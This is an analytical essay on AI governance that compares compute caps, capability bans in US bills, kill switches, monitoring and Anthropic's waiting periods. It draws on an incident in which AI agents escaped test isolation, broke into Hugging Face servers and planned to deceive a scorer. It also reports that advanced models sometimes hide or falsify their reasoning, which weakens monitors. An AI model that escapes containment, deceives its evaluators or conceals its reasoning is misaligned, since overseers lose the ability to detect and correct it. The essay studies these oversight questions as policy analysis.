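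OpenAI has moved in this direction. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, and it now monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the ExploitGym run of June 27 would probably have stopped. (A bill in the House would go further and let the government shut down risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, reported two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.)

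A large company can afford these measures. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also thinks its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had since improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July. In another experiment, giving the models the software and instructions OpenAI uses in its public products cut their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

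A sudden jump in ability could also defeat containment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. They went from running code on one Hugging Face server to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The monitors also depend on models writing down what they intend to do. In July the agents were very open about their intentions in their reasoning, even when they planned to deceive the scorer, but Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Containment designed for one generation of models may therefore fail with the next, and even if containment works, the dangerous model still exists.

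### Whether a compute cap would have prevented it

A low enough cap on training compute would have prevented this incident, because OpenAI could not have built the models. It is uncertain how low the cap would have needed to be, because OpenAI has released no compute figure for either the research model or Sol, and describes the research model's size only by comparing it with Sol.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would almost certainly have been enough, and a cap at 10^25 probably would have been too. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A flagship model from 2026 is unlikely to have used less than 10^25. Newer models do not always use more compute, however. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, though it expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs. A cap at 10^26 might have blocked both models. Epoch AI estimates that a model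 first passed that level in February 2025. Under a cap at 10^27, which Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* propose, OpenAI might have been able to train the research model legally.

The cap would also have to limit post-training, as the MIRI draft does. The misbehaviour grew during reinforcement learning, and a rule that counted only pretraining would let a developer add unlimited reinforcement learning to a permitted model.

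Even a strict cap on training compute would only have delayed models with these skills. If the research model took 10^26 FLOP to train, developers held to 10^24 could match it after about four years if training efficiency tripled each year, or after two years if it rose tenfold each year. A training cap also does not limit how many copies of a permitted model a company runs at once, and the number of copies mattered a great deal in July.

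A cap would be a disproportionate response to this incident alone. Either of the two lower limits would have banned GPT-4 and nearly every leading model since, while better monitoring and isolation would probably have contained the agents with far less disruption. The argument for a cap is that later models could defeat those measures or do irreversible harm before anyone noticed. Containment at OpenAI also doesn't protect against other developers' models. OpenAI expects many of them, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

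## US bills that would ban superintelligence by definition

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for a ceiling on AI when they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. They released the full text on September 23. The bill would impose a permanent ceiling defined by capability and, until a new regulator is ready, a pause defined by compute.

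### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

The bill would prohibit building or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the day of the announcement, sets a lower threshold. A system would count if it matched human performance across "a broad range" of domains, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Given how close Mollick found Fable 5.2 to human experts, a prosecutor might argue under the summary's wording that the best current models are already superintelligent.

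A second prohibition covers less capable systems. It applies to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six, beginning with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The list also includes hacking and, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's modifying its own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, and it counts use inside a company as deployment. The ban would therefore apply to a model like OpenAI's internal research model. Read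 literally, it would also apply to anyone who has downloaded an open model with one of the traits.

The pause is based on compute and covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same threshold the EU uses. As Stan explains, it would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release. The United States would therefore have a temporary compute cap, ten times as high as the one in the MIRI treaty draft, that would later become a licensing threshold.

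The condition for ending the pause is easy to check but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department vacant, or hasten its end by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules.

The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The magazine Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

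### A testing programme without a pass mark

Two senators, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a milder bill a year earlier. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines superintelligence but does not ban it. An AI counts only if it has three characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings and towards broad goals.
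- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

Requiring all the conditions makes a definition much harder to meet than requiring any one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress turned this definition into a ban, and that a prosecutor had an 80 percent chance of proving each characteristic, independently of the others. The chance of proving all three would be

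0.8^3 ≈ 51 percent

Under a list of six traits, any one of which is enough, a prosecutor with only a 20 percent chance on each would do better:

1 − 0.8^6 ≈ 74 percent

The duties in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill depend on compute instead. They apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, once they take steps to begin a training run. A developer must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over its code, training data and weights. It may not give outsiders access to the model unless it complies. The minimum fine is $1 million a day, which after 110 days would equal the estimated cost of a training run of that size.

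But the model does not have to pass the tests. Even if it excelled at every dangerous task, a company that had cooperated could still sell it. Officials would use the results to advise Congress on permanent rules, including the option of nationalising AI development if superintelligence seemed likely. The bill's looser definitions do less harm than they would in a ban, because they only determine what models are tested for. For example, it counts any AI that "behaves contrary to its instruction" as a loss of control, a definition that would include ordinary software bugs and would be absurd in a criminal law.

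The energy secretary can propose replacing the compute threshold, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts it. Unlike the EU's arrangement, this prevents an agency from widening the law on its own, but it could leave an outdated threshold in place for years.

In March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, a member of the Senate Commerce Committee, cosponsored the bill (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). By then the speaker of the House had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI until after the November election. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including the one from Sanders and Casar, lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

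### Powers to block a model or shut it down

Other proposals do not define superintelligence but give the government or the developer a way to stop a particular model. After the July incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, promoted a bill that would require AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can activate. A switch works however the model was made and does not depend on predicting the model's abilities. However, someone must notice the danger in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July. The switch also cannot stop a stolen copy or one that people have downloaded and modified.

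In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be hard to show for an unreleased system, because officials would need strong evidence about its abilities, probably from the developer, and a danger that might take two years to develop could fail to count as imminent. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a different draft, which Senate negotiators were considering in September. It would let the government block a release first and leave the company to challenge the decision in federal court. The evidence might be the same under both drafts, but under Anthropic's the model could stay on sale while the government built its case.

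The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it sets no legally enforceable ceiling.

### One planned run under two bills

Suppose that a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It knows the size of the run but not what the model will be able to do:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the company has no duties, because the run uses less than half the threshold. If post-training took as much compute again, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, still just below the threshold. If the company also spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP having another model write some of the training text, counting that compute would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26, just above the threshold. The bill has no detailed counting rules like the European Commission's, so the company and the government could disagree about whether the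 law applied.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could not start the run during the pause, even if it had good reason to think the model would be harmless. The table shows the same run at later stages.

| Stage | What the company must do | What a prosecutor could prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the pause | Not start the run | Its size, from chip contracts, code and power records |
| After the pause, before training | Hold a charter and submit a plan | That the charter or plan is missing |
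| After training, before any tests | Not possess a system with a banned trait | The model's size, but little about its abilities |
| After internal tests find a banned trait | The same | The trait, and what the staff knew |
| After the model causes harm | The same | That it had at least the ability it used |

Once training is over, the company might be committing a crime without anyone knowing. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would look for evidence that executives had been warned. A forecast, based on smaller models, that the full model would probably be able to automate AI research would be damaging. A company that never made such a forecast and never tested the finished model would leave much less evidence. The law could therefore discourage the tests it depends on, unless it also required them and protected companies that promptly reported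 the results. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities suggests that the sponsors expect some models to exceed the legal limit and be repaired.

A prosecutor might not always have to wait for a finished model, because the sponsors' summary also includes penalties for attempts. In American law, an attempt generally requires proof of intent and a substantial step towards the crime. The company's chip contracts might be enough to prove an attempt if it had also told investors that this run would produce superintelligence, but not if it had promised them a better programming assistant.

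The company could also shrink the run to just under 10^25 FLOP. If training methods improved threefold a year, the smaller run would match the original plan after

ln 4.8 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.4 years

or about 17 months. With tenfold yearly gains it would take 8 months. The smaller model would need no charter or approved plan, but the ban on dangerous traits would still apply to it. In this way the capability ban covers a gap that the compute line leaves. It would do so only if someone tested a model that had never needed approval.

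### Proving an ability in court

Some of the listed traits are much easier to prove than others. Hacking leaves records, and a single successful break-in shows that a model can hack. Prosecutors would not need to estimate the model's full ability, so weak tests would miss offenders more often than they would cause wrongful convictions.

Speeding up AI research is harder to prove. A defence lawyer would cite the low end of METR's November estimate for Anthropic, a 30 percent increase, and ask whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Reason notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier. On that reading, a model that did even part of a research team's work by itself might break the law. The prosecution would still have to attribute the ability to a particular system, and METR's estimate covers the whole company.

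Superintelligence itself raises a problem of counting. Suppose that a court accepts a list of ten domains with ten tasks in each. A model beats people at nine tasks in each of five domains and at four tasks in each of the others:

(5 × 9) + (5 × 4) = 65

The model beats humans at most of the tasks (65 of 100) but in only half of the domains (five of ten). The definition refers to domains *or* tasks, so a prosecutor could presumably use whichever count produced a conviction. The result also depends on which humans the model has to beat. If the standard is the median adult, a model could count as ahead in a domain where every specialist outperforms it.

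The other definition, based on the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, describes the harm directly, but no safe test could show the whole ability. Prosecutors could prove parts of it, such as skill at hacking or deceiving people, and call experts to explain how the parts might combine, but the defence would call experts who disagreed. The MIRI treaty draft defines superintelligence in nearly the same words, but an inspector under that draft would never have to prove that a model met the definition, because the rules set their limits in FLOP.

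American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is clearly open to such a challenge, since many ordinary improvements in AI could lead to it. The six named traits are more specific, and rules from the new department could define them more precisely.

### The dispute over banning an ability

The argument for the Sanders–Casar approach is that it bans the abilities people fear. A developer who finds a way to reach a dangerous ability with a fiftieth of the compute can escape a compute cap but not a ban on the ability. The ban applies equally to a small distilled model, an old model with better post-training and a system the company never releases. Its vagueness might even help, because an executive who risks 20 years in prison for recklessness has a strong reason to stop well short of the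 banned abilities. This creates a safety margin without a regulator having to calculate one, but developers of harmless systems would hold back too.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The sponsors present the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised at some point to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. Casar told Roll Call that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

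Reason objects that the bill would punish developers for what their systems could do rather than for harm they have done. Existing law also does this, for instance by forbidding private possession of nuclear weapons, and waiting for the harm makes little sense if the harm is human extinction. But a violation would be harder to prove than possession of plutonium, which an inspector can identify with an instrument, because experts can disagree for months about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

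Reason's stronger argument is that the bill may already ban existing models. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of traits. If the sponsors are right, the law would make leading companies' current systems illegal as soon as it took effect, and the debate about human-level performance would hardly matter. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs, but this answers a broader charge than Reason's. A narrow medical system might well have none of the traits, but the general-purpose models that now contribute to science could have several.

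Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), written before the full text came out, he calls the bill naive about how hard AI abilities are to measure and warns that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thinks a permanent ban by the United States alone would guarantee that it fell behind. Sanders proposes diplomacy to address the concern about China, telling Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev and that "we can do that again now". The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy, but the domestic ban would not depend on one.

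Marcus prefers wording by Aguirre, under which developers could build systems with greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they can control them. This shifts the burden of proof to developers, so uncertainty about a model would count against them. The restriction would also end automatically once developers could meet the standard, whereas only a new act of Congress could lift the Sanders–Casar ban. But someone would still have to decide before training which systems were general and autonomous enough to need permission.

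Casar has since suggested a narrower law. In November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and he later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on it might attract Republican votes. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, as Reason points out, so a skinny bill would need a definition. Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, is one candidate. A law limited to AI research would avoid the argument over "most domains" and could apply even to a model that miscounts coffee mugs. The evidence would be in internal company records of the kind Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment. Prosecutors, unlike METR, could subpoena those records.

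## Rules that combine compute, tests and waiting periods

The Sanders–Casar bill contains a compute limit and a capability ban that would work independently. In other rules, one type of measure depends on the other. For example, Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, used compute to schedule its capability tests.

### Testing after every fourfold increase

Anthropic promised to test a model for dangerous abilities whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold since the last tests, and at least every three months, even in the middle of a training run. Testers had to fine-tune the model before testing it. A result above the next danger level could trigger the pause that Anthropic had promised in its policy.

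A developer can count compute continuously with almost no effort, whereas a good test takes weeks of work. If the rule requires tests after every fourfold increase in compute, the developer only has to be confident that an increase of that size cannot turn a model that passes the tests into a dangerous one. Nobody has to know how much compute produces a dangerous model. The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase away from the danger level. Testing after every fourfold increase therefore left a factor of 1.5 to spare.

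A fourfold increase in compute is a large step, covering about 60 percent of the distance from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, according to a rule of thumb from OpenAI staff. The steps also take longer as a run goes on. In a six-month run at constant speed, going from a sixteenth of the total compute to a quarter takes about five weeks, and going from a quarter to the full amount takes four and a half months. The three-month limit was partly meant to cover such gaps.

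Effective compute also depends on the developer's estimate of how much more efficient its methods have become. If a new model uses twice as much compute as the last one and its methods are 2.5 times as efficient, its effective compute is five times as high, so a test is due. But if the developer estimates that the methods are only 1.5 times as efficient, the calculated figure is three times as high and no test is due. Inspectors could check the amount of hardware, but they would have trouble checking the efficiency gain.

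Anthropic relaxed the schedule in October 2024 so that testers would not have to rush. It kept the fourfold step but replaced the three-month limit with six months' worth of post-training improvements. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic built its assessments around regular Risk Reports instead. By then its tests for AI research were close to saturated, and a testing schedule adds little when almost every new model gets a top score.

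### A compute limit that tests adjust

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button". A compute limit would determine which training runs must stop, and capability tests would help decide where to set it. Licences, a global register of hardware and chips with built-in limits would enforce the limit.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not want test results to trigger the pause directly, because testers can look only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Aviation engineers can calculate risks from long records of known failures, but advanced AI is new and may fail in ways that nobody can predict. A compute limit avoids this problem and applies before training starts. They also considered basing the trigger on the speed of a cluster's memory and of the links between its chips. They judged both measures too complex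 for a clear trigger, though useful in an investigation.

A fixed limit weakens as training methods improve, so under the proposal an expert panel would revise it regularly and could act quickly. The panel would measure training efficiency with a broad set of capability tests. In an invented example, the limit is 10^25 FLOP and the best model trained at the limit scores 70 on these tests. A year later, another model scores 70 after only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Methods have become four times as efficient, so the panel divides the limit by four.

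This relies much less on the tests than a capability ceiling does. Testers only have to decide whether two models are equally capable, not whether a score of 70 is dangerous. If they underestimate both models by ten points, the comparison still holds. It would fail if both models got nearly every question right, or if one developer had trained its model specifically for the tests.

The adjustment always comes late, because somebody has to train the more efficient model before the panel can learn from it. Developers would also have a reason to hide their best methods, since a good result would lower everyone's limit, including their own. One unusual company could change the limit drastically. Magic matched a leading open model with about a fiftieth of the compute, and dividing 10^25 by 50 gives 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which sixteen H100 chips can reach in under ten months. If the panel ignored such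 a result, the limit would be too high for the company with the best methods. If it lowered the limit to match, inspectors would have to find very small clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the choice of tests to further research and want a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

### How much protection a second check adds

An example with invented figures shows what a test can add to a compute cap. Suppose that experts expect a dangerous ability to appear at 10^27 FLOP, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. A cap at 10^25 FLOP is two standard deviations below their estimate, so if the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on that scale, there is a 2.3 percent chance that a model trained at the cap has the ability.

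If training methods become ten times as efficient each year, the experts' estimate falls to 10^26 FLOP after one year, and the chance rises to 16 percent. After two years the estimate equals the cap, and the chance is 50 percent.

A regulator could also test every model trained under the cap. If the test misses the ability one time in five, and its errors are independent of the cap's, each chance falls by four fifths. The table compares this combination with a cap ten times lower and no test.

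| Rule | Chance at the start | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap at 10^25 FLOP | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| Cap at 10^25 FLOP plus the test | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| Cap at 10^24 FLOP | 0.1% | 2.3% | 16% |

The lower cap is safer than the test at first but less safe after two years. Lowering the cap tenfold offsets exactly one year of improvement in methods, whereas the test removes the same share of the risk however outdated the cap becomes. Lowering the cap every year also helps, even if the reductions are too small to keep up with better methods. If regulators lowered it threefold each year while methods improved tenfold, the risk after two years without a test would be 17 percent, compared with 50 percent under a fixed cap.

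The figures for the combined rule depend on independence. The full calculation is

chance of failure = P(cap lets the ability through) × P(test misses it, given that the cap let it through)

The second factor is the test's error rate for the surprising models, those that become dangerous with less compute than expected. This rate could be much higher than the average. A new training method that produces the ability with little compute may also produce it in a form that testers do not recognise. Testers may also examine a model well under the cap less closely because they expect it to be harmless. A model that is more capable than its developers realise may also be better at hiding what it can do. If the test missed three out of five of these models, the chances would be 1.4, 9.5 and 30 percent.

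The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues could also link the cap to the model checks. If the panel used the same tests to set the cap and to check the models, both would miss any ability the tests didn't cover. The cap and the checks are more likely to be independent if separate teams handle them using different tests, and if the testers do not know how much compute a model used.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

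A third kind of limit restricts what companies may use their models for. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

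He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He considered such a delay pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

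The essay set no number for the limit on progress, but his second essay, published on November 30, did. It proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it substantially.

Amodei prefers a waiting period to a simple ban because recursive self-improvement (RSI) can mean very different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Banning only that would leave today's practices untouched, even though Anthropic's engineers already produce eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as in 2021–2025. Amodei uses the term for activities ranging from a model writing code that filters training data, which companies have relied on for years, to models building their successors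 without people intervening or understanding the work. He calls the latter "full RSI" and thinks no company should do it. A waiting period lets people keep using AI in research but breaks the chain between one model and the next.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt (Parekh, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later.

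### Which models have to wait

Both versions of the waiting period depend on a model's capabilities, and neither mentions an amount of compute. The proposed law would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's own rule covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A small model would have to wait if it outperformed every earlier one, but a huge model that was no better would be exempt. This avoids relying on a compute threshold that may become outdated, but somebody has to judge whether a model's capabilities have advanced enough to require a wait, and Anthropic makes that judgment under its own rule.

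A company could try to avoid a wait by improving its models in small steps. In a made-up example, a gain of ten points counts as significant, and a company's models score 100, 104, 108 and 112. No model is ten points better than the one before it, so a rule that compared each model with its predecessor would never apply. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a better rule, which compares each model with the last one that completed its wait. If the model that scored 100 had waited, the one that scored 112 would have to wait too.

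Under that proposal, a developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and could use that version only for safety tests until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. If any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait, the rule would cover the whole model family. Models below a fixed level of ability would be exempt, and a developer that wrongly declared its model exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

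Training could continue during the wait. If it had to stop, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would accumulate during the pause. The rule would produce evidence about each version before the company relied on it.

The hash proves which version the developer registered, but not that its researchers refrained from using it during the waiting period. Chips running a forbidden experiment look the same from outside as chips serving customers. An evaluator would need the company's internal logs to see which model had written a piece of research code, so checking compliance with a waiting period depends on the kind of inside access Amodei wants for embedded evaluators.

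### How much time the measures gain

Anthropic also announced a second, separate delay, postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted this delay, and the company will extend it if it is dissatisfied with its progress. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

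In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates what each measure would achieve. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and used its model of how AI speeds up AI research. His figures are medians from wide ranges.

| Measure | How often it applies | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
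| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | After each new frontier model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Proposed wait of 60 to 90 days | After each new frontier model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay happens once, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues throughout. When the big run begins in January, it can use any better methods the researchers have found by then. The extra security work may still justify a six-week delay, because a stolen model could do harm much sooner than Anthropic's next one.

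The estimate for the longer wait assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate likewise assumes the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress.

A waiting period gains more time because it recurs, but research continues then too, with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days costs

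w × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

days of research at the new speed. With a model that speeds research up by 10 percent, a 14-day wait costs 1.3 days and a 60-day wait 5.5 days. With a model that doubles the speed, they cost 7 and 30 days. The wait therefore has a larger effect when each model is a bigger improvement on the last. This fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

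Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay a later milestone, superintelligence, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their result is not independent confirmation. But all of these estimates are far below the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even if a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by twice as long as they estimated, the delay would be about eight months.

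### Too little, or the wrong approach

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, uses a simpler calculation. He supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Anthropic's promise would then delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is more than twice the delay that Gould and Bostock found, because they assume that research continues during the waits.

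After the first essay, Häggström compared AI development to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres per hour. He took Amodei to be proposing a speed of 50, and thought the only safe choice was to stop the car. After the second essay, he revised Amodei's proposed speed to 85. He also objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do, because he thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally. The driving comparison assumes that the edge is close and that slowing down does not help the driver see it. Amodei thinks researchers can learn from current models where the danger lies, so he considers extra time more valuable than the comparison implies.

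In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions the strategy behind the measures. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead makes this strategy work better but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy encourages Anthropic's competitors to race towards superintelligence as well, and that the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. In his view, Amodei asserts without argument that careful engineering and some caution can make the risks very small. He supports Amodei's position that a federal law should generally leave states free to adopt stricter rules.

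Some of the calls made in September went further than a fixed waiting period. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, backed this on September 28. Its statement, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit...* (Brakel, 2026), also asked countries to invest in technology for verifying what AI hardware is doing, to make a treaty with China possible. Like Finke's safety conditions for a compute cap, this limit is hard to apply, because the statement does not define recursive self-improvement or explain how anyone would establish that it had become safe.

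Amodei rejects a full stop, or even a pause, as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason is a stronger objection to stopping alone than to a treaty that also binds China. Lifland accepts part of it. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead. The benefits are a reason to end a pause eventually, but they don't determine how long it should last. Lifland expects researchers to need many years to make superintelligence safe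 with high confidence, far longer than the American lead over China, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### Why a speed limit is not a ceiling

A waiting period limits how often a company can build a new generation of models, but not how capable those models can become. Suppose each generation has to wait 60 days before it helps build the next, and building takes no time. The company could then build at most six generations a year. With a 90-day wait the maximum would be four, and with a 14-day wait it would be 26. At six a year, the company could build 18 generations in three years, and the last could be as powerful as its developers could make it. A ceiling would stop the first generation that exceeded it, however slowly the company had reached that point.

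A waiting period can become a ceiling if it ends only when a model passes a test, because a model that never passes can't be used. The agency in Amodei's proposal could come close to this by repeatedly extending the wait, though only for AI research. His legislation would separately let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. That would be a ceiling, with the same measurement and timing problems as other capability thresholds.

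Lifland and his colleagues would rather limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then move much of the compute from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by a year, several times as long as the waiting periods. They do not think a year would be enough, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

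In their illustration, a company cuts the share from 64 percent of its compute to 19. Cotra's simple model, in which labour and experiments matter equally, gives a rough idea of the effect:

√(19 ÷ 64) ≈ 0.54

Methods would improve at a little over half the previous speed. If AI systems did all the research, improvement could fall to about 30 percent of that previous speed, because their labour would need compute too.

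This limits the inputs to research rather than to a single training run, so a company could not avoid it by training a smaller model. AI would still improve under it, so it is not a fixed ceiling. The auditor would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research, as Anthropic must when it exempts safety work from its 14-day wait. That can be difficult because training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and a better research assistant.
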